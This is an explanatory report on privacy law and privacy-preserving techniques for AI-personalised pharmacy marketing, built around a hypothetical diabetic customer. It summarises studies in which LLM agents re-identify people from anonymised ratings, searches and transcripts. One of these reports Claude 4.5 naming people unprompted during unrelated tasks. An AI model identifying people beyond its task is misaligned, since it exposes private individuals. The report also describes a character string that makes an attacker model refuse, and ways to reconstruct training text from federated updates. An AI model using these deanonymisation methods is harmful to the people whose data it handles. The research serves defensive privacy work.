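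The Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the proposal leaves it out. An ad aimed at people whose purchases suggest loneliness or money trouble might fall outside Article 12, because neither is special category data. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds many valuable ideas in the proposal but questions its scope, coherence and how well it would protect consumers.

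Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements widespread across the EU. A chain that builds its targeting around inferred health conditions now might have to dismantle it within a few years.

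## Checking a campaign against United States law and rules elsewhere

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Federal laws cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records and data that websites collect from young children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can also act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. Privacy World's *Oklahoma Act Relating to Data Privacy* (2026) counts 24 states with consumer privacy laws, up from 20 at the start of the year. Most of these state laws let companies use ordinary personal data for targeted advertising until the customer objects.

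Suppose the pharmacy chain opens shops in California, Maryland and Washington state and considers the same three plans: segment emails, emails written from each member's record, and an uploaded customer list. The federal CAN-SPAM Act allows it to email members without prior consent, but each email needs an honest subject line and a working way to unsubscribe. Using health information or uploading the customer list raises harder legal questions.

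### What the FTC can punish

A company can break the law without making a false promise, because its practices can be deceptive or unfair in other ways. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause customers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition.

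In 2023 the FTC brought three cases against companies that had sent health data to advertising or analytics companies:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Payment | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, prescription discounts | It gave Facebook, Google and others data on users' medicines and conditions | $1.5 million penalty | No sharing of health data for advertising |
| BetterHelp, online therapy | It used clients' email addresses and the fact that they had sought therapy to target ads | $7.8 million, for refunds | The same, plus no sharing of personal data to retarget visitors |
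| Premom, ovulation tracking | Its app sent Google and others data that revealed users' fertility and pregnancies | $100,000 penalty, plus $100,000 to two states and Washington, DC | No sharing of health data for advertising |

The GoodRx case is very close to the pharmacy's third plan. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Against GoodRx* (2023), the FTC alleged that GoodRx compiled a list of people who had bought heart medication, then uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising IDs to build custom audiences. The FTC called this unfair because GoodRx hadn't obtained "affirmative express consent". It also accused the company of deception because GoodRx had promised never to share health information with advertisers. The company's advertising carried a "HIPAA Secure" seal, though AllOnGeorgia notes that the health-privacy law HIPAA didn't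 cover the company.

BetterHelp hashed the email addresses it uploaded, but the FTC did not count this in its favour because BetterHelp knew that Facebook could match the hashes to Facebook users. Premom revealed information about users' fertility through the names its developers had given to events in the app. When a user logged such information, the app reported an event whose name described it, much as a pharmacy's pixel might report a page address ending in "/diabetes/foot-care".

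The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It based the GoodRx and Premom penalties on the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies that keep consumers' health records to report breaches. The FTC applies the rule to unauthorised sharing as well as hacking. A loyalty-card database may fall outside this rule, but the ban on unfair and deceptive practices would still apply. All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's interpretation. The Markup's *The FTC Is Taking on Telehealth’s Data Sharing Problem, Starting with GoodRx* (2023) reports that GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing. The Markup tested GoodRx's website the day before the FTC filed the case and found it was still sending health data to a Google-owned advertising platform.

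Besides banning health data in advertising, the order required GoodRx to tell recipients to delete the data they had received, and to get opt-in consent before most other sharing of health information. IAPP's *A healthy dose of consent* points out that the FTC expected extra care with inferences too. If the pharmacy uploads a list called "Foot care, repeat buyer", the FTC may not treat it as ordinary shopping data.

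### When HIPAA covers a pharmacy's records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical information held by health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that work for them. A pharmacy that bills insurers electronically is a covered provider, but not everything it sells creates a medical record. A company with other lines of business can formally separate its healthcare operations. HIPAA's privacy rule then applies only to records from those operations, under regulations reproduced in Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2020). If the chain has done this, the rule covers Dana's prescription records but usually not the loyalty-card record of her buying foot cream.

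According to Coastal Carolina University, a non-prescription product may get more privacy protection if she pays at the pharmacy counter instead of the self-checkout, because pharmacy counters typically have separate payment systems. The chain shouldn't copy prescriptions into its marketing database, because they stay protected when they move to another department.

Under HIPAA, a pharmacy generally needs a customer's written authorisation to use protected health information for marketing, which includes most messages that encourage someone to buy a product. Refill reminders are an exception. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, says in *What types of communications fall within the “refill reminder” exception to marketing?* that the exception also covers messages about generic versions of a current medicine, taking it as directed, and prescriptions that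 lapsed within the past 90 days. A drug manufacturer can pay for these messages, but the payment must be reasonably related to the pharmacy's costs. The exception doesn't cover messages about a second drug that might be taken with the first, according to HHS's *Do communications about specific adjunctive drugs related to the currently prescribed drug*.

It is less clear whether the chain could use Dana's metformin prescription to send her an offer for foot cream. Bourque's *Office for Civil Rights (OCR) Clarifies Scope* gives the similar example of a pharmacy that makes a list of customers who take blood-pressure medicine to target them with products, and concludes that the pharmacy needs authorisation. But HHS's *Marketing* describes another exception, for messages about a healthcare provider's own health-related products. The chain could argue that an email about its own-brand foot cream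 qualifies. That argument would fail if a manufacturer paid for the email, because a 2013 amendment generally requires authorisation for paid messages other than refill reminders. The chain plans to leave prescriptions out, which avoids the question.

Customers can also sign away HIPAA's protection. The American Medical Association's *Privacy in Retail Health Care Settings* (2024) warns that some consent forms allow a retail health company to pass on a patient's file, after which HIPAA may no longer apply to it. A loyalty scheme that offers points for signing such a form could therefore move prescription data into ordinary marketing with the customer's formal agreement.

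In its bulletin *Use of Online Tracking Technologies by HIPAA Covered Entities and Business Associates*, HHS tried to apply HIPAA to some tracking on public web pages, including trackers that recorded a visitor's IP address on a page about a health condition. A federal court in Texas struck down that part of the bulletin in June 2024, and HHS later withdrew its appeal, according to LexBlog's *Shortly After Its Online Tracking Technologies Bulletin Is Declared Unlawful* (2024). Dana's search for "metformin upset stomach" on the chain's public website is therefore probably outside HIPAA, though state law may still protect it.

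### Inferred health data in Washington and Maryland

Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health data that HIPAA doesn't, including conclusions a company draws from ordinary purchases. *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy*, from the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, gives the example of a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score", evidently a reference to the Target story. A record of buying a non-prescription medicine counts as health data only if the company infers something about the customer's health from it. The act therefore doesn't cover the record of Dana's foot cream purchase alone, but it would cover the label "likely type 2 diabetes".

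The chain would need Dana's consent to create that label for advertising, and separate consent to share it. To sell it, the chain would need her signed authorisation, which lasts for one year. Customers can sue over violations, which few other state privacy laws allow.

Segment labels are harder to judge. "Foot care, repeat buyer" describes purchases, but a company might use it because many people in the segment have diabetes. *Washington My Health My Data Act*, a legal commentary, criticises the attorney general's guidance for doing little to settle the law's scope. For instance, under the guidance, toiletry purchases "ordinarily" aren't health data, which leaves room for exceptions. A cautious company would record why it created each segment, since the segment's purpose may decide whether the law applies.

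Maryland goes further. Even with consent, a company may collect or use sensitive data only where strictly necessary for a product or service the customer has asked for. Health data under the law includes anything a business "uses to identify" a person's physical or mental health, according to TrueVault's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act*. If Dana asked for a diabetes newsletter, the chain could keep the information it needs to send it, but couldn't put her in a diabetes segment just to sell her more socks.

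Maryland also bans the sale of sensitive data. Manatt's *Maryland Law Raises Bar on Sensitive Data, Data Minimization and Children’s Privacy* and JD Supra's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act* (2024) both describe the ban as absolute. Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Ban on Personal Data Sales Creates Stricter Compliance* (2025) describes an exception for data integral to a specific service, but that exception belongs to the rule on collecting and using data. The law applies to data processing from April 2026 onward and covers companies that handle data on at least 35,000 Maryland consumers, or fewer if they earn enough from selling data.

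Most other state laws require consent for sensitive data but allow its sale once the customer agrees. California instead mainly gives people a right to limit how companies use such data. The four newest laws, in Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont, require consent and take effect in 2027 or 2028. Vermont will also require companies to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models, according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026).

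These four laws exempt companies regulated by HIPAA as well as the medical data. A pharmacy chain might therefore be exempt from a law that applies to a supermarket selling the same foot cream. Maryland's law exempts only the medical data, so it covers the chain's loyalty records.

### What "sell" and "share" mean

OpenAI writes in its US privacy policy, "We don't 'sell' Personal Data", putting "sell" in quotation marks, as Zoltan points out. The same policy describes sharing limited data with marketing partners. Both statements can be true because some state laws define selling narrowly.

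In Utah and Virginia, giving another company data counts as a sale only if the data is exchanged for money. California, Colorado and Connecticut also count exchanges for "other valuable consideration", according to AdExchanger's *Don’t Sleep on Maryland’s Strict New Data Privacy Law*. California separately defines "share" as giving personal data to another company for ads based on someone's activity across different businesses, websites or apps, even if no money changes hands. A company that gives an ad platform its customers' cookie IDs for free may be able to say it hasn't sold them, but in California it must still let people opt out of sharing.

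Under the broader definition of a sale, a company's claim that it doesn't sell personal information can be false. The cosmetics retailer Sephora told customers that it didn't sell personal information, while trackers on its website collected data about them. California's attorney general argued that Sephora had sold the data by exchanging it for analytics and advertising services. Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle the case.

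Sending data to a supplier normally isn't selling or sharing if the contract limits the supplier to working for the company. The pharmacy chain's model provider can qualify for this exception if it doesn't use members' data for its own purposes. A social network can't qualify when it uses a customer list to find people on its platform. California's regulations give almost exactly this example, with a clothing shop instead of a pharmacy. The chain must therefore treat uploading a list of California customers as sharing and leave out anyone who has opted out.

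Opting out of targeted advertising may not stop the chain's own emails. Most state laws define targeted advertising as ads based on a person's activity across unrelated companies' websites or apps, and exclude ads based on activity on the company's own site. Dana could opt out and still receive emails written from her purchases until she unsubscribed. In the EU, if a person objects to direct marketing, the company must also stop the related profiling.

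### Honouring a browser's opt-out signal

People can opt out of every website's data sales at once by using a browser or extension that supports Global Privacy Control. The browser sends a short signal with each page request, and about a dozen states, including California and Maryland, require companies to honour it. From 1 January 2027, California will require browsers to offer the setting, so many more people may use it.

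In California, the company must treat the signal as an opt-out from selling and sharing for that browser and any profile linked to it, even one without a name. If the company knows who the visitor is, the opt-out also covers their account and any offline sharing. It must then show the visitor that it has honoured the request.

The pharmacy's website should check for the signal before it requests the script for OpenAI's pixel. If Dana signs in with the signal turned on, the chain must also take her off the customer list it uploads the following week. This is easy to get wrong because the web team usually controls the pixel and the marketing team controls the list. To test it, the chain could sign in as a fake member with the signal on, then check the browser's traffic for the pixel and the next list for the fake member.

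### California's risk assessments

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply when a company uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a significant decision about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The company must explain the system beforehand, let people opt out in many cases, and tell those who ask how it reached a decision. Companies already using such systems must comply by 1 January 2027.

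These rules don't cover advertising. Earlier drafts covered behavioural advertising, but the state's privacy agency removed that provision before approving the final version in 2025. A model can therefore choose Dana's email without triggering the duty to explain the decision.

The same package contains rules on risk assessments, which do cover much advertising. A company needs an assessment before it sells or shares personal data, or processes sensitive data. The pharmacy would need one for its uploaded list and any health labels, but probably not for ordinary segment emails sent without sharing data.

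The assessment must describe the purpose, the data, how long the company keeps it, who receives it, the likely harms and the safeguards. The company must also weigh the benefits against the risks. A data-flow map, an inference audit and a test of whether individual records increase sales would provide most of the evidence.

Companies must complete the assessment before starting an activity in 2026 or later. For older activities that continue, they have until 31 December 2027. They must send the agency their first summary information by 1 April 2028. Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont will also require assessments for targeted advertising, but Alabama won't.

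### Children and teenagers

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and other services that know they are collecting a child's data. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had to comply with most of the changes by 22 April 2026.

A service must now ask parents for separate consent before it discloses a child's data to other companies, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC made clear that disclosures for targeted advertising or for training AI models aren't integral. A parent can therefore let a child use an app without letting the app share the child's data with advertisers. Companies also can't keep children's data indefinitely, and they need a written policy on when they will delete it.

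The pharmacy's loyalty scheme is for adults, but the rule would cover a toothbrushing game on its website. The chain should keep advertising pixels out of the game, and any ads there should be contextual. Several states also protect teenagers. Alabama will require consent for targeted advertising to people aged 13 to 15, and Maryland bans targeted ads to anyone a company knows or should know is under 18. In September 2026, a House subcommittee advanced a bill on parental consent for children's data after setting aside a proposed social media ban, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

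### The 2026 subpoenas and chatbot advertising

In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information about possible consumer protection violations. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported this, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed it. The demands reportedly run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026).

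No public evidence shows that the investigation concerns ads in ChatGPT, and Anthropic's assistant has no ads. But the FTC could compare OpenAI's privacy promises with its internal records, much as it did with GoodRx. Those records could also show whether OpenAI links shop visits to ChatGPT accounts. Neither the subpoenas nor Montana's demand to Meta over Muse is a finding that a company broke the law.

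A 2025 Utah law bars companies that offer mental health chatbots from using what someone types to decide whether to show them an ad, choose the product or adapt the message. The only exception is deciding whether to advertise the chatbot itself. Companies can show other ads if they label them clearly, but those ads must effectively be the same for everybody, since the law prohibits even contextual ads based on the conversation. It doesn't cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

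### South Korea, Brazil and India

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act requires separate consent for sensitive data, including health, beliefs and sexual life. In 2024 the country's privacy regulator fined Meta about 21.6 billion won (roughly $15 million) for collecting sensitive data on some 980,000 Facebook users and making it available to advertisers without valid consent. Meta had also used the pages people liked and the ads they clicked to create advertising topics about homosexuality, gender identity and defection from North Korea. In South Korea, the pharmacy would probably need separate consent before using purchases to build a diabetes segment, whereas a typical US company might argue that it holds only shopping data.

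Brazil's General Data Protection Law applies its rules on sensitive data to any processing that reveals such data and could harm the person. It also bars companies from sharing health data with each other for economic advantage, with exceptions mainly for healthcare and pharmaceutical services. The chain might use the pharmaceutical exception to coordinate a patient's medicines with a clinic, but it would struggle to justify sending a social network a list of likely diabetics on the same grounds. Unlike most US states, Brazil doesn't list the customer's consent as a general exception to this ban.

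India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act requires consent for most commercial uses of personal data that customers haven't volunteered for that purpose. It has no special category for health data, so putting a customer in an ordinary discount segment might require the same consent as labelling them diabetic. The Act also bans targeted advertising to anyone under 18, with limited exemptions, so a 17-year-old in India would have stronger protection from personalised ads than one in much of the United States. The main duties apply from May 2027, under the timetable the government set in November 2025.

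### Whether companies should ask first

The choice of default can matter more than the wording around it, because many people never change a setting. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the chain's 200,000 members change the default setting. If members have to opt out, 190,000 remain available for the uploaded list, but if they have to opt in, only 10,000 are available, too few to reach OpenAI's minimum of 25,000 matched users.

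Supporters of opt-out rules argue that they preserve the benefits of data use while letting people who object refuse. ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, favours opt-outs for ordinary data and consent for sensitive data. It opposes a single opt-out for all companies because people might restrict data sharing broadly without considering the effects on society or the more precise controls available. It also argues that strict limits on collecting data are expensive. Constant requests for consent may also lead people to agree without reading closely. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Representative Cliff Bentz told a June 2026 hearing he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes".

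Supporters of consent reply that opt-outs leave the work to people who may not know what a company is doing. For this reason, the American Medical Association wants retail health companies to use opt-in consent with plain explanations. The argument is particularly strong for inferred traits because customers rarely see or expect them, but that also means a consent request may not help customers much. A limit on the use of health data, such as Maryland's, protects Dana even if she misunderstands the request or clicks without reading it.

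Congress is considering a compromise that would remove Maryland's stricter rule. The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, would let people opt out of targeted advertising, require consent for sensitive data and override state laws on the same subjects. ITIF argues that one national standard would reduce costs and protect everyone equally. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told the hearing that companies could still use data however they pleased if they disclosed it in a policy few people read. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

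## Keeping customer records away from the model

Laws and contracts can restrict what a model provider does with Dana's record, but the provider can't leak or misuse the record if it never receives it. The table lists eight ways to limit what outsiders get, roughly in the order a builder would try them.

| Technique | What it hides, and from whom | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting fields | The deleted data, from the model's provider | Whatever the remaining fields suggest |
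| Coarse categories | Exact products, from the provider | Traits common among a category's buyers; rare combinations |
| Removing identifiers | Names and card numbers, from the provider | Identity and health, through the basket |
| Rewriting text | Some clues to traits, from anyone who reads the new version | Clues the rewriter missed; the original text, if the rewriter runs elsewhere |
| Personalising on the device | Raw records, from the server | The finished text, the choice of product, clicks |
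| Federated learning | Raw records, from the server that trains the model | Training text, through the model updates |
| Secure enclave | Data in use, from the computer's operator | The output, logs, and data exposed by hardware flaws |
| Data clean room | Each company's customer records, from the other company | Totals that reveal individuals; exported audiences |

The pharmacy's segment emails already keep members' records out of the model. But if the chain opened an online shop with thousands of products, a developer might go back to the draft prompt based on Dana's record.

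### Deleting fields and blurring purchases

Loyalty schemes collect far more data than a marketing email needs. *From Public Data to Private Information* (2025) describes supermarkets storing a customer number, the date and time of each purchase, and every item with its quantity, price and promotion. Some cards add bank or insurance data.

A developer can test whether the model needs a field by generating a few hundred emails with and without it. If the emails are equally good without it, the developer should delete it. Dana's year of birth would probably make no difference, and the prompt can also leave out her name because the mailing software can add it afterwards. Her searches might improve the emails, because "numb feet at night" helps a model choose foot cream. The chain should delete them anyway, since they are the clearest sign of diabetes in the prompt. It has to delete them before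 it sends the prompt, because the provider would still receive them if the chain only told the model to ignore them.

The next step is to replace products with categories. "Urea foot cream" could become "foot care", which still suggests a foot problem, or "personal care", which reveals much less. A badly chosen category can reveal more than the product did. If the chain filed seamless socks under "diabetic care", it would add a health claim that doesn't appear on the receipt.

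Broad categories protect a customer's privacy less when the customer has bought from many of them. Berke and colleagues trained classifiers using only the categories of people's Amazon purchases, and these predicted gender with an AUC of about 0.9. A combination of categories can also be unique to one person. Twenty categories, each either bought from or not, give 1,048,576 possible combinations, about five times the number of members. Thousands of people might buy from each of Dana's categories while nobody else buys from exactly the same set.

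*How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018) therefore recommends coarsening the fields together. Under a standard called k-anonymity, at least k people must share each combination of values that remains. If k is 100, someone who knows Dana's purchases has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking out her record. But if all 100 people have diabetes, that person learns that Dana has it without finding her record. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), a study of Australian medical billing records, found that making the data less precise substantially reduced its usefulness but made people only gradually harder to identify.

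### Why removing names isn't enough

If the prompt leaves out Dana's name and card number, a stranger who reads it can't immediately tell that it is about her, but someone who already knows some of what she bought may be able to. In 2015, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, with the names removed. The place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the people. Berke and colleagues note that the risk was higher for women, and that later research suggests such risks are understated for marketing data, which follows people for longer.

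*How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* objects that singling out a record isn't the same as identifying a person. An attacker also needs a source that links the purchases to a name, and if the data covers only a sample of people, the true match may be someone outside it. These points are fair but don't help the pharmacy much, because its file covers every member and several outsiders have named records of the same purchases, including Dana's bank and any advertising platform that receives them through a pixel. *Health Data in an Open World* concluded that a bank could easily identify its own customers in the medical billing data.

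Matching anonymous records to people used to take skill and time. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether AI agents could do it from plain instructions. They gave an agent two of a person's Netflix ratings, with the dates shifted by up to three weeks and some of the scores changed, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous rating histories. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and one using Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 56–60% for a method that experts had designed for the task. With eight ratings, the GPT-5 agent succeeded 99% of the time.

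The same researchers used search histories that AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent with web access made 10 identifications that the researchers could confirm from public sources. Histories with fewer clues would be harder, but once an agent has identified someone, every search in the history about illness or debt is linked to that person's name. Agents can also identify people unprompted. In a separate test with invented data, Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases when its task didn't involve identifying anyone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes agents that search the web to find the people behind anonymous online profiles.

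Removing names also doesn't hide the condition. A search for "metformin upset stomach" suggests diabetes no matter who typed it. The provider may not know that the prompt is about Dana, but the pharmacy does, and its software sends the model's reply to her address, so she could still get an email about diabetic foot care.

If the chain needs a code to match replies to members, it should create a new random one for each prompt. With a permanent code, the provider could link 52 weekly prompts into a year-long record of Dana's shopping.

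### Rewriting text to hide traits

Software can find names easily, but a writer's traits usually show up in scattered details. Newer anonymisation methods look for those details by using a language model as a simulated attacker. It infers the writer's traits and identifies the words that revealed them. A model then rewrites the text, and the two steps repeat.

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to do both jobs on the user's own computer. When they penalised it only for clues that led to correct guesses, it learned to disguise clues instead of removing them, and a stronger attacker could still work them out. Penalising every confident guess, right or wrong, fixed much of this problem.

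In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) also measure which words get the most attention from a model when it guesses a trait, and focus the rewriting on those words. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model identify a text's purpose. The system then keeps the details that serve that purpose and removes other clues or makes them vaguer.

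| Method | Traits guessed correctly before | After | Usefulness (1 = original text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, best balance | 62% | 26% | 0.82 |
| The same, most private version | 62% | 20% | 0.68 |
| The same, on harder texts | 78% | 33–38% | 0.71–0.78 |
| Yan and colleagues, against GPT-4o | 71% | 27–28% | 0.81–0.87 |
| Shen and colleagues, first set of texts | 65% | 35% | 0.92 |
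| The same, second set | 61% | 41% | 0.92 |

These methods clearly work better than ordinary redaction. In Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's main test, a Microsoft tool that blanks out names and similar details lowered the share of correct guesses only from 62% to 61%. With the newer methods, attackers still correctly guessed between a fifth and two-fifths of the traits.

The usefulness scores aren't comparable between studies, and they can hide large losses. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's score averages readability, faithfulness to the original meaning and freedom from invented details. Their most private version scored 0.98 for readability but only 0.42 for meaning, so its text was fluent but had lost much of the original content.

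Yan and colleagues found that rewriting works less well for traits with few possible values, such as gender and income level, because the attacker can still make a reasonable guess. Diabetes status has only two values, so it may be hard to hide too. All three studies used short online comments, most of them invented, and tested eight traits such as age, location and occupation. None tested health traits or shopping baskets, or measured whether the rewritten text would still help to sell products.

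Yan and colleagues got much lower figures, under 5%, by adding a string of characters that made the attacker's model refuse to answer. To find the string, they needed the model's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't fully provide. The clues also stay in the text, so a person could still read them.

Hiding someone's identity differs slightly from hiding their traits. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) started with 53 interview transcripts from which an AI agent had already identified the speaker or a small group of candidates. After a standard tool had removed names and other identifiers, agents with web search still identified 26 to 40 of the 53 speakers, depending on the model. The researchers then used a web-searching model to find the unusual details in each transcript that could identify the speaker, and rewrote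 only those parts. After this, the agents identified between 0 and 7 speakers. The rewritten transcripts kept 72–76% of the information the researchers tested for, compared with 96% after the standard tool.

When a model was given a short instruction to anonymise the transcript, 11 to 18 people remained identifiable. With a longer instruction that also listed what to preserve, 23 to 33 did. A developer who adds "keep all the useful details" to an anonymisation prompt may therefore undo much of its effect.

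Rewriting helps the pharmacy most with free text. "Dana R. returned the urea cream because it made her left heel bleed" could become "A customer returned a skin cream because it caused irritation". The chain should run the rewriting model on its own computers, because otherwise an outside provider would receive the original complaint.

### How well people hide their own traits

Customers could in principle rewrite what they type to hide a personal trait, but the 240 Americans whom Wang and colleagues tested blocked the inference only 28% of the time. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time when given the same text and told which trait to hide. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it used more general words.

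The researchers examined 124 of the participants' rewrites. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy, appearing in 60% of them, but it worked least often, 37% of the time. Making details more general worked 67% of the time, and making the text ambiguous worked 71% of the time. The researchers had picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are useful for comparing strategies but higher than people would normally achieve.

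In one example, the task was to hide the education of a writer whose text began "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!" Replacing "MBA" with "getting my degree" worked, but deleting "career-wise" didn't, because it left "MBA" in place. Rephrasing Dana's search as "stomach trouble from metformin" would be the same mistake, because it still names the drug.

### Personalising on the customer's device

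A disguised profile can still be risky to share. If it contains enough information to personalise a message, the provider can keep querying it to learn more about the customer. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2026) make this argument for leaving the profile on the customer's device. However, a model small enough to run on a phone usually writes worse than a large one on a server.

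Salemi and Zamani's method, published in January 2026, uses both. When the customer asks a question, the process runs as follows:

1. The device searches the private records and selects the ten most relevant to the question.
2. It sends only the question to the server, where a large model drafts the next ten tokens, which are words or parts of words.
3. A small model on the device reads the question, the private records and the draft. It compares the probability it gives each drafted token with the probability of its own first choice.
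4. If the drafted token is at least 5% as probable as the first choice, the device accepts it. Otherwise, the device substitutes its first choice and discards the rest of the draft.
5. The device returns the accepted and corrected tokens to the server, after masking recognisable identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. The server drafts the next ten, and the process repeats until the answer is finished.

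Suppose Dana asks what to buy for sore feet, and the server drafts "Try a pair of running shoes". Her phone has a record that she buys seamless socks, so it might change "running" to "seamless". The server would then continue from "Try a pair of seamless" without receiving her purchase records.

In tests on personal questions, the answers scored 90–96% as high as those produced when the server received the private records directly. The device generated only about 9% of the tokens, but an average answer took 24 seconds.

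The leakage test had another language model guess one attribute of each of 200 users, such as occupation, religion or location, from five options. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model was right 55% of the time when given only the question, 58.5% when also given the personalised answer, and 100% when given the full private records.

The method therefore added much less leakage than sending the records. The 3.5-point increase was seven extra correct guesses out of 200, which could be chance, although the true increase could be several points higher. The main leak was the question itself, which the method doesn't hide. In a second test, the attacker had to pick the right user from five similar profiles and was correct 24% of the time with the answer and 22.5% without it. When the other profiles were chosen at random, the attacker could identify the user from the question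 alone nearly every time.

The attack was also weaker than one the server could make. The attacker saw the question and the finished answer, but a real server would also have its own draft, so it could tell exactly which words the device had changed. In Dana's case, the change from "running" to "seamless" is the most revealing part of the exchange. A dishonest server could also write drafts designed to provoke corrections about diabetes.

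The study doesn't show how well the method would work for advertising, because it tested question answering and didn't include health among the attributes. An advertising system also has to choose a product, charge the advertiser and count sales. If Dana's phone requests an ad for diabetic socks from a server, the request reveals her likely condition, no matter how privately the phone wrote the text. The 55% and 58.5% figures also don't apply to a weekly email, because it doesn't begin with a question.

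This approach also has practical obstacles. The pharmacy's records come from its tills, so the chain has them even if the small model runs on Dana's phone. The chain could run the small model on its own server, but that would hide the records only from the model's provider, not from the chain. Salemi and Zamani tested models with downloadable weights because the commercial interfaces available at the time didn't let a device correct a draft partway through.

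A simpler design would suit the pharmacy's app better. The app could download the same set of ready-made offers for every customer and choose one on the phone. The chain would learn nothing about Dana from this unless the app reported which offer it had shown or she tapped on the offer.

### Federated learning

Federated learning is meant to protect records during training, whereas client-side generation protects them when a model writes a message. A server sends a copy of the model to each participant, such as a phone or a regional branch. Each participant trains its copy on its own data and returns an update, a long list of changes to the model's weights. The server combines the updates to improve the model, then sends it out again.

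The raw records stay where they are, but the updates depend on them. In many models, for example, the table that converts words into numbers changes only for words that appeared in the training text. An update that changed the entries for "metformin", "numb" and "feet" would reveal a lot about Dana's searches. More advanced attacks try possible sentences to find text that would produce the same update.

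*SOMP* (2026) reports that earlier researchers reconstructed whole batches of text exactly from combined updates, and describes a method designed for larger batches. The attacker in such studies is often the server, which follows the rules but examines what it receives. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), the attacker is another participant, who recovers other people's text from the combined update. *TIGER* (2026) warns that the failure of existing attacks may understate the real risk, because small numerical changes easily disrupt some of them.

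Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of many updates to the server, which makes attacks harder but doesn't remove all traces of the individual texts. Differential privacy can limit how much any one person affects the result. The finished model can also memorise records, so the chain would still need to run its tests with fake members.

Federated learning makes most sense when several organisations want to train a model together without pooling their data. The pharmacy chain already keeps all its purchase records in one database, so splitting the training between branches would add work without hiding anything from the chain.

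### A reported leakage rate of 0%

*Personalized Risks and Regulatory Strategies of Large Language Models in Digital Advertising* (Feng, Dai and Gao, 2025) compares an ad recommender trained on users' devices with one trained in the cloud. The recommender uses BERT, an older language model that represents text as numbers. The paper reports a "privacy leakage probability" of 0% for local training and 5% for cloud training, and gives the local system 10 out of 10 for privacy.

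The paper doesn't describe an attack, define a leak, identify an attacker or give the number of attempts, so it is unclear what these percentages measure. It attributes the 0% to the data staying on the device, which is a feature of the design and not a test result.

The paper reports five "privacy leakage incidents" for a recommender that picks ads at random, more than for any other system. This result is also hard to explain, because picking ads at random requires no personal data. The paper also records which systems uploaded user data to a server, including the random one. These numbers may therefore reflect assumptions about uploading more than anything the researchers observed.

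The local system still sends some information off the device. According to the paper, it uploads model parameters, which are then used to generate tags describing the user. If the server can turn Dana's parameters into the tag "foot care", that tag reveals something sensitive about her even though the server never received her basket. Her device may reveal more when it requests an ad or reports a click.

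A proper test would record everything that leaves the device, including model updates, tags, ad requests and clicks, and run an inference audit on that data. The researchers would also report the number of attempts, because even if all 100 independent attempts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Secure hardware enclaves

Some companies will still want a large model running on someone else's computer to read individual records. In theory, the model could work on encrypted records without decrypting them. Salemi and Zamani note that this often makes the computation more than 1,000 times slower, so companies use special hardware instead.

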